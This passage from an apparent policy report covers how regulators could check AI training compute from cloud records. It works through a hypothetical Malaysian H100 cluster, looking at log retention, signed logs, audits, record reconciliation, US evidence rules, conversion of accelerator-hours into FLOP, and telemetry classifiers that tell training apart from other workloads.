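AWS's CloudTrail logs what people do in an account, such as starting a machine. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, customers can look back 90 days, and each search covers one account in one region. Microsoft also deletes entries in Azure's activity log after 90 days. Customers can save these logs for longer, and AWS sells storage that keeps them for about seven years.

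Bills are kept the longest, but their detailed figures are not. AWS's *Configuring multi-year and granular data* says that customers can see up to 38 months of monthly figures in AWS's cost-analysis tool if they turn the option on. Hourly figures, and daily figures for individual machines, go back only 14 days. In *Generally available*, a Microsoft blog post, jozfjon (2025) wrote that Azure customers could retrieve 13 months of cost and usage data through the website and up to seven years through a programming interface.

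The table lists the published periods from shortest to longest. Google's periods for account logs and hardware measurements are somewhat longer than its rivals'.

| Record | Provider | How long customers can retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware measurements less than a minute apart | AWS | 3 hours |
| Hourly costs, and daily costs by machine | AWS | 14 days |
| One-minute hardware measurements | AWS | 15 days |
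| Five-minute hardware measurements | AWS | 63 days |
| Log of account actions | AWS and Microsoft | 90 days |
| Hardware measurements | Microsoft | 93 days |
| Log of administrative actions | Google | 400 days |
| Daily and monthly costs | AWS | 14 months unless the customer extends the monthly figures |
| Hourly hardware measurements | AWS | 455 days |
| Hardware measurements | Google | 24 months, with less detail after six weeks |
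| Monthly costs | AWS | 38 months if the customer turns this on |
| Cost and usage data | Microsoft | Up to seven years |

Suppose the 90-day reservation in Malaysia runs from 1 January to 31 March 2027 and the provider keeps records for as long as AWS does. The entry for starting the machines would drop out of the 90-day history on about 1 April, the day after the run ends. A verifier who began on 1 July would still find monthly bills and hourly hardware measurements, but the ordinary customer tools would no longer show who started or stopped the machines, or which machine each hour's charge was for.

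These periods cover only what customers can retrieve, and a provider may keep its own copies longer. Heim and colleagues found that providers set retention periods by the sensitivity of the data and by legal and business need. Invoices should survive because tax law generally requires companies to keep them for years (seven in Malaysia). A verifier should therefore ask the provider to preserve the hardware measurements first, then the account logs, and finally the invoices.

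### Signed logs

A customer who exports a log can edit it before handing it over, and CloudTrail has a way of exposing this. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character in the file gives a different one. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes the procedure:

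1. CloudTrail delivers log files to the customer's storage and computes a hash of each one.
2. Every hour, it writes a "digest" file that lists the past hour's log files and their hashes.
3. It signs the digest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one.
4. It copies the previous digest's signature into the new digest, which links the digests in a chain.

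If the Malaysian customer edits the log for 1 January to show 248 machines starting instead of 2,048, the log's hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If the customer then corrects the hash in the digest, the digest's signature is no longer valid. If the customer deletes both files, the next digest still contains the missing digest's signature, so a verifier can tell that a digest is missing.

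CloudTrail's log file validation protects a log only after CloudTrail delivers it. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* shows that a digest lists the log files delivered in its time range, so the digest can't reveal an event that CloudTrail never logged. CloudTrail also records commands to the cloud service, not work inside the machines. A customer could start 2,048 machines with one command and then train five models on them without adding another entry.

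According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, validation is on by default for new logs set up through the website, but the customer can turn it off. The chain would then stop. This proves nothing by itself, but a verifier should ask about it if it happened the week before a large reservation began.

AWS is in a different position because CloudTrail signs the digests. To change records from the first hour of January at the end of March, someone with access to the private key would have to re-sign about 2,160 digests, which a program could do quickly. They would also have to replace every copy that had left AWS, because a verifier holding even one later digest could expose the change.

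Other records could get the same protection with fairly little effort. The provider could hash each day's billing and scheduling logs and send the hash to an outside party the same day. Ninety daily SHA-256 hashes take up less than 3 kilobytes and reveal practically nothing about customers. If the provider later altered a log, the log would no longer match the hash already sent. This doesn't help if the log was false when it was hashed, so the verifier would still need a physical measurement to compare the log with.

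Microsoft describes the entries in Azure's activity log as generated by the system, and customers can't change or delete them while the log is in Azure. This restriction doesn't let an outsider check whether Microsoft itself has altered the log.

### What audits already test

Large cloud companies already pay auditors to examine their billing systems. A financial auditor judges whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatements, which are errors large enough to matter to investors. For large companies listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the auditor to assess the company's controls over financial reporting. These controls include limits on who can change prices, customer accounts and billing software, so a clean report makes it less likely that one employee could rewrite a bill unnoticed.

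A verifier needs to catch much smaller errors than those that matter to investors. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, the whole Malaysian reservation would cost about $71 million. Auditors often start from 5% of pre-tax profit when deciding whether an error is material, which would be $5 billion for a company earning $100 billion. If the provider left out the entire cluster, the error would be about a seventieth of that threshold.

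Financial audits also test amounts of money, so they may miss the computing hours that a verifier most wants to find. Hours covered by credits may bring in no revenue, and a company removes sales between its own subsidiaries when it combines their accounts.

SOC reports, which accountants prepare for a service company's customers, are more relevant to whether records are complete and unaltered. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect the customers' financial statements, such as those that keep invoices accurate. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the company chooses, other topics such as whether its systems process data completely and accurately. For a Type 1 report, the accountants assess how the controls are designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

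A verifier should read a SOC report's description of the system before relying on the report, because the description may leave out particular regions or exclude a local operator or landlord on whom the service depends. A report on the provider's global billing system might not cover the Malaysian company that runs the machines.

None of these reports certifies a number of FLOP. Accountants need accepted criteria to test a claim against, and they have none for training compute. They would need rules for counting operations in different number formats and for estimating utilization, for example. They could already do a narrower "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which an accountant carries out checks that the parties specify and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. The parties could ask the accountant to count the accelerators by serial number, recalculate the available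 hours and compare them with the usage lines. These checks would test the hours, and engineers would then convert the hours into FLOP.

### Machines that meter themselves

Computer scientists have tried to build meters that neither the customer nor the provider has to take on trust. Sekar and Maniatis (2011) set out the problem in *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services*. They wanted customers to be able to confirm that their applications had consumed the resources on the bill, and that the consumption was justified under a policy agreed in advance. For instance, an application might have used more processor time than necessary because another customer's work was slowing it down. The paper described the obstacles and possible approaches but did not present a complete system.

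*Towards Verifiable Resource Accounting for Outsourced Computation* (Chen, Maniatis and colleagues, 2013) describes ALIBI, a system that puts a small monitoring program underneath the provider's own software. The monitor measures how much processor time and memory each customer's virtual machine receives and reports the figures to the customer, who can compare them with the bill. Because the provider's software runs on top of the monitor, it can't easily give the monitor false figures. The paper reports that ALIBI tracked both resources efficiently.

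Later designs used confidential computing to put the meter in the processor's protected area. S-FaaS, which Alder and colleagues presented in 2019, measures the time and memory that short programs use. It added less than 6.3% to their running time on standard tests. AccTEE, from Goltzsche and colleagues the same year, inserts counting instructions into the customer's program before it runs, with a maximum overhead of 10%.

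All three systems metered ordinary processors. Their overheads might not carry over to accelerators, but a 6.3% slowdown on the Malaysian cluster would use up about 2.2 million accelerator-hours. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list security features built into AI chips as one possible way to verify how the chips are used, but warn of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

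Another problem with applying this research is that it was largely about billing disputes, in which the customer wants to prove that the total is too high and so has every reason to check the meter. A verifier worries about missing hours, which the customer and provider may both be happy to leave out. A monitor also can't count work done on a machine where nobody has installed it.

### Who could falsify what

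The risk of false or missing records depends on who would have to cheat. A customer can edit its own copies of bills, delete the job logs on its machines and send false measurements of accelerator activity. It generally can't change the provider's meter, but there have been exceptions. In 2011, Zhou and colleagues showed that a flaw in Xen, a program for sharing one computer among several customers, let one customer use as much as 98% of the processor's time, whatever its fair share. That kind of theft matters less when customers rent whole machines, since the provider bills for the machine.

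An employee of the provider may be able to alter a database or issue a false credit, but one person would have trouble making all the other records match, because the customer has its own copy of the bill and the customer's bank has a record of the payment. The risk is greater if the same person can change both the billing software and the logs of changes to it.

Local staff could falsify information at the source by reporting working machines as broken, connecting machines that are missing from the inventory, or mislabeling the power meters. The central records in Virginia would then accurately reproduce false information from Malaysia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who are accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that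 one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection, and that the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. A verifier should therefore check that the machines work as well as count them.

The risk of incomplete or altered records is greatest when the provider is also the developer or has invested heavily in it. Such a provider can reclassify use across several systems at once, and its customer may have no reason to object. If the provider is only an investor, the developer is still a separate company with its own records and perhaps other shareholders. When one company is both provider and developer, the useful checks are mostly outside it.

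| Who might cheat | Records most at risk | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own copies of bills, job logs, identity details | Provider's records, signed logs |
| One employee of the provider | Individual bills, credits or account entries | Customer's copy, payments, logs of changes |
| Local staff or operator | Inventory, repair records, power readings | Power company's bills, chip shipment records, inspection |
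| Provider that has invested in the developer | Credits, in-kind computing, descriptions of use | Developer's records, investment agreement, power company |
| Provider that is also the developer | Nearly all internal records | Chip suppliers, power company, former employees |

### Reconciling the Malaysian cluster

Reconciliation combines these checks by testing whether separate records add up to the same total. Avellar and Grunewald propose a version for audits of cloud providers, in which the provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the total accelerator-hours it billed. This would catch mistakes and some altered job logs. But the provider carries out both steps, and unbilled work could be missing from both figures. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely on documents that the company being examined could falsify.

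A better total is the number of hours the machines could have worked, which depends only on the number of accelerators and the length of the period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies this logic to treaties. A data center would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would verify as much of it as they could. The data center would then have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation.

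For the Malaysian cluster, the total is 35,389,440 accelerator-hours. Assume the contract is not prepaid and charges only for machines delivered in working order. The amounts below are invented.

| Category | Accelerator-hours | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|
| Invoiced | 31,000,000 | Invoices, payments, usage lines |
| Used but covered by credits | 2,000,000 | Usage lines, credit notes |
| Idle or in repair | 1,400,000 | Repair records, power readings |
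| Unexplained | 989,440 | None |
| Total available | 35,389,440 | Inventory and dates |

The unexplained hours are 2.8% of the total. If the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed in the 16-bit format, those hours could have produced about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Even at full speed in the faster 8-bit format, which no real run sustains, they would have produced about 7 × 10^24.

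The verifier should still find out how the missing hours are spread. If 57 machines are missing from the records for all 90 days, they might be spares or part of a small hidden project. If the whole cluster is missing for about 60 hours, the cause might be a late handover, which the scheduling log should confirm.

Some of the gap may come from time zones. Malaysia is eight hours ahead of UTC, the standard time that many billing systems use. If the bills follow UTC and the site's logs follow local time, records for the same dates would cover periods eight hours apart, and 131,072 accelerator-hours at each end would appear in only one of them. Late corrections to the bills can also cause a mismatch, so the verifier should use the final bill for each month.

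The idle and repair hours deserve just as much suspicion, because the explanation for them comes from the provider. If hardware failed at the rate of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, the cluster would have about 700 failures in 90 days. If each failure put one machine out of service for a day, repairs would account for about 134,000 accelerator-hours, less than a tenth of the 1,400,000. The rest would have to be idle time, and the power readings for those machines should be low. The verifier needs readings for each rack, because a 4% drop in the whole building's electricity use could also mean that the busy machines were running at a slightly lower load.

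At 35% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7.9 million accelerator-hours. The credited, idle and unexplained hours total only 4.4 million. If the inventory is right, a run of that size must therefore have used some of the invoiced hours, which may be spread over several accounts.

Small gaps can also add up. Ten clusters with the same unexplained share would together leave about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for, enough to pass the EU threshold if one developer could combine them. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer trying to evade a treaty might spread a run over many smaller sites, and suggest that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

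The calculation also would not reveal machines that were never in the inventory. If the site had 500 such machines, the table could balance without them. Shipment records would help reveal the extra machines, as would electricity use well above what the declared machines need. Baker and colleagues propose physically secured chips that would rerun parts of the declared work, and sensors such as power meters to estimate whether that work accounts for all the computing at a site. They regard the approach as promising, but it needs new equipment and more research before states could rely on it against a determined opponent.

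### Using the records in an American court

In court, the party offering a record must first show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party claims. The other side may then object that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true.

Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for business records. Someone who knew of the event, or a person or system passing on that knowledge, must have made the record at or near the time, and making such records must have been a regular practice of the business. The other side can still keep a record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared was untrustworthy. Invoices and scheduling logs fit the exception well. A report that the provider writes for a lawsuit may not, because the Supreme Court held in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) that a railroad's accident report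 was not made in the regular course of its business. In a criminal trial, the defendant may also have the right to question whoever wrote such a report. An investigator should therefore ask for the original logs.

Several appeals courts have held that measurements a machine makes automatically are not hearsay, because no person made a statement. Power readings would probably qualify. The party offering them still has to show that the system produces accurate results, and since December 2017 Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to show this in a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies of electronic files, which are usually verified by comparing hashes. The other side can still challenge the accuracy of the contents.

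Foreign business records need a certificate too. Rule 902(12) covers civil cases, and a separate statute covers criminal ones. The signer must be subject to criminal penalties in the country where they sign if the certificate is false. An investigator who needs scheduling logs held by a Malaysian company may need one of its employees to sign, which could be difficult if the company opposes the case.

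Because 4.4 million billing lines are too many to read to a jury, Rule 1006 lets a party present a summary if it makes the underlying records available to the other side. An expert witness would need to convert the hours into FLOP, and under Rule 702 the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. The reconciliation would help, since the expert could say how many hours the records leave unexplained and how much those hours could change the FLOP estimate.

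These rules matter less in an administrative case. Under BIS regulations, the courts' rules of evidence do not apply when the agency seeks a civil penalty for an export violation. The administrative law judge admits material that is relevant and not unduly repetitive, then decides how much weight it deserves. The judge could admit an unsigned spreadsheet from the Malaysian site, but might give it very little weight if nobody could explain where the figures came from.

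## Converting billed accelerator-hours into training compute

An expert who converts the Malaysian customer's hours into training compute multiplies four numbers. The European Commission (2025) set out the calculation in guidelines for developers who need to know whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP:

training compute = number of accelerators × active seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

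Avellar and Grunewald propose the same formula for audits of cloud providers. The Malaysian cluster had 16,384 accelerators for 7,776,000 seconds (90 days), and an H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format. Multiplying these gives 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, the most the cluster could have done in that format during the reservation. Real runs are much slower than peak, so the verifier also multiplies by utilization. At 35% utilization, the run used 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

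| Term | Malaysian cluster | Where to find it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | 16,384 | Scheduling record, checked against the bill | Using the final size of a cluster that grew during the run |
| Active seconds | At most 7,776,000 | Job logs or power readings | Using the whole reserved period |
| Peak FLOP per second | 989 trillion (16-bit) | Hardware type on the bill, then the manufacturer's specifications | Using the speed for the wrong number format |
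| Utilization | 35%, assumed | Chip counters, or comparison with published runs | Using the share of time the chip was busy |

### Active time

The Malaysian bill covers reserved time, which includes any days when the customer was still setting up the machines or had already finished. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 models, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for training the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. That would take about 78 days on the Malaysian cluster. If the customer's run was the same length, a verifier who counted all 90 days would overstate its compute by about 15%. Job logs give better start and stop times. If the customer won't hand them over, the provider's power readings should show when the machines were busy.

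Clusters can also change size during a run. Suppose the provider delivered 8,192 accelerators for the first 30 days and all 16,384 for the other 60. A verifier who used the larger number throughout would overstate the hours by a fifth. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by applying the formula to each period separately and adding the results. For a cluster with more than one type of chip, the guidelines use an average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

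### Peak speed and number formats

A chip works faster but less precisely when it stores each number in fewer bits. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. The billing record identifies the chip but not the format, which depends on the customer's software.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their number format. The Malaysian cluster's ceiling is therefore 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the customer trained entirely in 8-bit, twice the 16-bit figure. In practice, developers mix formats, so a verifier needs the developer's technical documentation to determine which format most of the operations used.

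The H100's datasheet is another source of error. It gives the 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with a note that this assumes "sparsity", a feature that skips calculations when half of the numbers in a block are zero. Ordinary training of large models doesn't use sparsity, so a verifier who copied the datasheet figure would double the estimate. Newer accelerators add a 4-bit format at least four times as fast as 16-bit, so their advertised speeds are even easier to misuse.

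### Utilization in published runs

Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and a large job may stop when a single machine fails. The amount of compute lost varies from run to run. A verifier can estimate a realistic range for this loss from training runs whose developers published both the accelerator-hours they used and enough about the model to calculate its training compute another way.

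As a shortcut for that second calculation, the Commission's guidelines multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and then by six. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the data passes forward through the model. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. The shortcut works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

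*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Llama 3.1 405B as a dense model. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training took 30.84 million H100 hours, which would have produced 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at the chip's peak 16-bit rate, so Meta achieved about 35% of peak. The model card also gives a total of 39.3 million hours, but that covers all three Llama 3.1 models, and using it for the 405B model alone would give a misleading 27%.

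Meta's paper reports a higher utilization, between 38% and 43%, for periods when the job was running, and reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Running at about 40% of peak for about 90% of the time gives an average of about 36%, close to the figure calculated from the hours. A verifier who assumes 40% should therefore subtract time lost to interruptions, but one who assumes 35% should not, because the 35% already accounts for that time.

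DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in these formats. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of its parameters (37 billion of 671 billion) for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the shortcut gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33% of the chips' 16-bit peak over those hours.

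DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations in 8-bit, so it achieved about 17% of the peak speed for the format it used. A verifier who combined the 8-bit peak with Llama's 35% would have estimated twice V3's actual compute. The percentage and the peak speed have to refer to the same format. A verifier who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three times what the chips could have done at their 8-bit peak, so comparing the result with the hours would expose the mistake.

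Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion, according to its April 2025 model card. Both models use 17 billion parameters per token.

| Model | Year published | Accelerator-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 30.84 million (H100) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2.788 million (H800) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
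| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 5.0 million (H100) | 4.1 × 10^24 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 2.38 million (H100) | 2.2 × 10^24 | 26% |

These percentages are approximate partly because the shortcut leaves out some operations. NVIDIA's count for Llama 3.1 405B, 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, is about 9% higher than the shortcut gives. With NVIDIA's count, Meta's utilization would be 38% instead of 35%.

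The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilization. In one, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 H100 hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35%, the answer would be 4.6 × 10^23. The Commission doesn't present 50% as a standard assumption, and a verifier should not adopt it without evidence. Applying 50% to the hours for Llama 3.1 405B gives 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 44% too high.

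All four runs in the table used chips of the H100's generation, and developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their hours. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, but it did not give the number of training tokens, so the hours can't be used to calculate utilization. For a run on newer accelerators, 35% utilization is a rough starting point.

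### The Malaysian run and the legal thresholds

The Malaysian run would have stayed below the EU's 10^25 threshold only if its utilization was under 8%. The lowest utilization in the table is 23%, which would put the run at 2.9 × 10^25. If the customer used the whole reservation to train one model in the ordinary way, the bill alone is good evidence that the model passed the threshold.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, might be an exception. Producing text can use a very small share of a chip's peak speed, because each new token requires reading the model's parameters from memory again. If the Malaysian cluster had spent all 90 days on such work at 5% of peak, it would have done only 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But if it had spent 30% of the time on ordinary training at 35% of peak and the rest as before, the total would have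 been about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run looks very unlikely to have passed 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order and in California's law on frontier AI, but the verifier can't confidently rule it out from the bill without knowing the number format. To pass the threshold in 16-bit, the cluster would have needed about 79% utilization, roughly twice what Meta reported while its job was running. In 8-bit, it would have needed only 40%, but DeepSeek managed about 17%, and Meta reported a speed equal to about 20% of the 8-bit peak while training Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

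The estimate by Heim and colleagues that a 10^26-operation run takes around 60,000 H100s is too high. With the 90 days and 34% utilization they assumed, the formula gives about 38,000 when it uses the H100's 16-bit peak. The Malaysian cluster therefore has about 43% of the chips needed for such a run, instead of a little over a quarter.

The EU's threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the EU raised it to 5 × 10^25, for example, the Malaysian run would exceed it at 40% utilization but not at 35%, so the bill alone would no longer be enough to show whether the run was over the threshold.

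### Twelve million TPP in FLOP

TPP measures speed, so converting the November rule's limit of 12 million into training compute requires a length of time. TPP is speed multiplied by the bit length of the operations, so at 16-bit precision the limit equals 750,000 trillion FLOP per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. The limit allows about 750 H100s, which would do roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 35% utilization.

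They would therefore need more than 14 months to reach the EU threshold and about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the FLOP the chips can do without changing their TPP, because the speed doubles while the number of bits halves. At DeepSeek's 17% of the 8-bit peak, a year's total would still be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A company that stays just under the limit could still train a substantial model that performs well. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million hours would take 750 chips about five months. Training a model of Llama 3.1 405B's size would take them nearly five years.

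### Which operations count

Even an exact count of the cluster's operations might differ from the model's training compute under EU rules. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Recalculating all of them repeats the whole forward pass and adds about a third to the number of operations. The Commission's count and the shortcut formula both exclude these repeated calculations, but counters on the chips would include them.

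The Commission also leaves out research that improves a model only through what people learned, and failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. A cloud bill includes these if they ran on the same account. DeepSeek said its 2.788 million hours did not include earlier research and experiments, so if it had rented the chips, its bill would have shown more hours than it announced. A gap like that isn't evidence that the developer lied.

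The compute used in an experiment can count toward the training total if the developer uses the resulting model as the starting point for the final one. The Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model. A verifier should therefore ask for a list of earlier runs whose parameters ended up in the final model. Otherwise, a developer could call the first half of its training an "experiment" and report only the second half.

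Compute that never appears on the Malaysian bill may also count toward the model's total. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the data the developer rejects. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The developer could generate this data on a cluster in another country, so the Malaysian hours set an upper limit on the Malaysian cluster's contribution but not on the model's total.

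The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate their compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. It expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that reported 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP could in good faith have used anything from 3.1 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25. The margin matters more near the threshold, since a developer that reported 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25. To show that such a report was unreasonable, a verifier would need an estimate with a smaller error than the developer's.

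These rules may also have changed since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes new EU guidance from that year, some of it on general-purpose models, so a verifier should check which version of the rules applied when the developer made its estimate.

### Narrowing the range with telemetry

When a provider can't measure utilization directly, Avellar and Grunewald suggest assuming a default value or estimating utilization from power consumption. A verifier trying to show that a run must have passed a threshold should assume a low figure, such as 20%, so that the conclusion holds even if the chips performed badly. To show that a run can't have passed the threshold, the verifier should assume a high figure. For the Malaysian cluster, assuming 20% and 60% of the 16-bit peak gives 2.5 × 10^25 and 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

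Telemetry from inside each machine can replace the assumption with a measurement. Heim and colleagues note that accelerators have performance counters that record how much work they do, although reading them may require the manufacturer's software. On a bare-metal lease, the verifier may have to ask the customer for the readings.

Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports "GPU utilization", the percentage of time when at least one program was running on the chip. It can stay near 100% while the chip does a third of the calculations it is capable of. The Commission's formula uses almost the same name for a different quantity, so the two are easy to confuse. Using 100% in the formula for the Malaysian cluster would nearly triple the estimate. A better measurement for the formula is the percentage of time when the chip's tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in training, were active.

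Power readings are more useful for finding active hours than for estimating speed. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load and far less when idle, so the readings show when a machine stopped working. But Heim and colleagues point out that power does not rise in proportion to performance. A chip moving large amounts of data can draw a lot of power while doing relatively little arithmetic. Predicting a job's best possible utilization, and the power it should draw, is an unsolved research problem according to Baker and colleagues.

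Suppose the Malaysian job logs show that the run lasted 78 days, and the counters show that the chips averaged 40% of their 16-bit peak over the run. The cluster then did about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. If the software recalculated all its intermediate results, a quarter of those operations don't count under the EU's rules, leaving 3.3 × 10^25. The countable total is therefore between 3.3 and 4.4 × 10^25, a range of about 14% on either side of the midpoint, compared with a threefold range from the bill. The customer could narrow it further by disclosing the software's settings.

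The counters can also show whether a developer's declared figure is plausible. If the developer declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, the chips would have averaged only 8% of their peak over the 78 days. Readings of 40% would leave a gap too large for recalculation to explain. The developer might answer that most of the hours went to experiments. It would then have to identify those jobs and show that it did not build the final model from their results.

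## Telling training from other use and naming the developer

If a developer says it used its hours for experiments, that is hard to disprove from the Malaysian bill alone, and how the hours were used can decide the legal question. A single training run of about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP is far over the EU threshold, but the same hours divided evenly among five unrelated models would give each about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under it.

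A verifier has to show that the chips worked together on one training run. The verifier also needs separate evidence to name the developer, because the company on the bill may have rented the cluster for someone else.

### How a large training run looks from outside

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design (trying out ideas on a small scale), training, enhancement (refining a trained model on a smaller data set) and deployment (running the model for users). Customers also rent accelerators for graphics and scientific simulations.

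The hardware is the quickest clue that a customer is training a model. Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* notes that a customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is probably not hosting an ordinary website. The network is as informative as the number of chips. In a training run, the machines have to exchange results after every step, but a company serving a chatbot can run thousands of separate copies that never communicate. Paying for a fast network across 2,048 machines suggests training, unless the provider sells large clusters only in that form.

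The length of the reservation is weaker evidence. A 90-day term suits a project with an end, whereas a company that serves users needs machines for as long as it has users. But a company serving users might also rent for 90 days to cover a product launch or a delay at its own data center.

Telemetry is more useful, because a large training run keeps the chips steadily busy with little internet traffic. The chips calculate at the same time, exchange results, and wait for the slowest one before starting again. When a model serves users, requests arrive irregularly and usually fall at night. Scientific simulations are harder to rule out, because thousands of machines may work in step for weeks on a climate model. But many simulations use 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Counters that separate operations by number format could distinguish the two, but according to Heim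 and colleagues, providers would not usually collect them for an individual customer.

The table combines the paper's expectations with inferences from how each kind of work is organized.

| Sign | One large training run | Serving users | Many small experiments | Scientific simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular across the whole cluster | Mostly within small groups | Within separate groups | Often heavy and regular |
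| Traffic with the internet | Little | Steady, following users' day | Little | Little |
| Chip activity | High and fairly constant | Varies with demand | Groups start and stop separately | Often constant |
| Power draw | Rises and falls in step | No steady rhythm | Several weaker rhythms | Sometimes in step |
| Number format | Mostly 16-bit or lower | Mostly 16-bit or lower | Mostly 16-bit or lower | Often 64-bit |

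Traffic between machines is the best evidence of whether a customer was doing one run or several. If all 2,048 machines exchanged data with one another for weeks, they were probably doing one job. If they formed 16 groups of 128 that never exchanged data with each other, the customer was running at least 16 jobs.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into the table. While the model is writing answers to learn from, its chip activity may look like that of a model serving users. If there is also almost no internet traffic, that activity may be a sign of training.

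### The 95% result

Researchers have built programs, called classifiers, that learn to recognize a job from hardware measurements. The figure that policy papers cite most often is 93% accuracy, which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They labeled 3,430 jobs from the MIT SuperCloud, a research cluster whose operators published its monitoring data, and invited others to identify the neural network behind each job. The jobs covered 26 versions of network from ten families, for tasks such as recognizing images and processing text. The 93% came from their best classifier, which used about a minute of measurements from each job.

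In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) instead used data from the whole job. They divided each chip's record into 100 or 1,000 stretches and calculated the average or the variation of seven measurements in each, including power, temperature and memory use. Their best classifiers reached 95% accuracy or slightly more.

Every labeled job in the MIT data was AI training. The classifiers learned to distinguish one kind of neural network from another, and were not tested on distinguishing training from running a finished model for users or from a climate simulation. Ansari describes the result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which would be a more useful ability than the one the researchers tested.

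Heim and colleagues write that the result may not carry over to the largest clusters because the researchers mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They also write that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Cluster size is another reason. The part of the MIT system with accelerators had 224 machines with two chips each, so the Malaysian cluster has nearly 37 times as many chips. The language models in the data were BERT and a smaller version of it, both tiny by current standards.

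The test may also have been easier than it looks. Weiss and colleagues describe splitting 19,481 chip records, rather than the 3,430 jobs, into training and test sets. Two chips from the same job could therefore have ended up in different sets, and the classifier would then have been tested on near copies of records it was trained on.

### Newer tests and uncooperative customers

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a verifier could tell that a chip is being used for training. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training, serving language models, scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier used nine basic measurements that the chips report once a second without slowing the job. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were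 not training.

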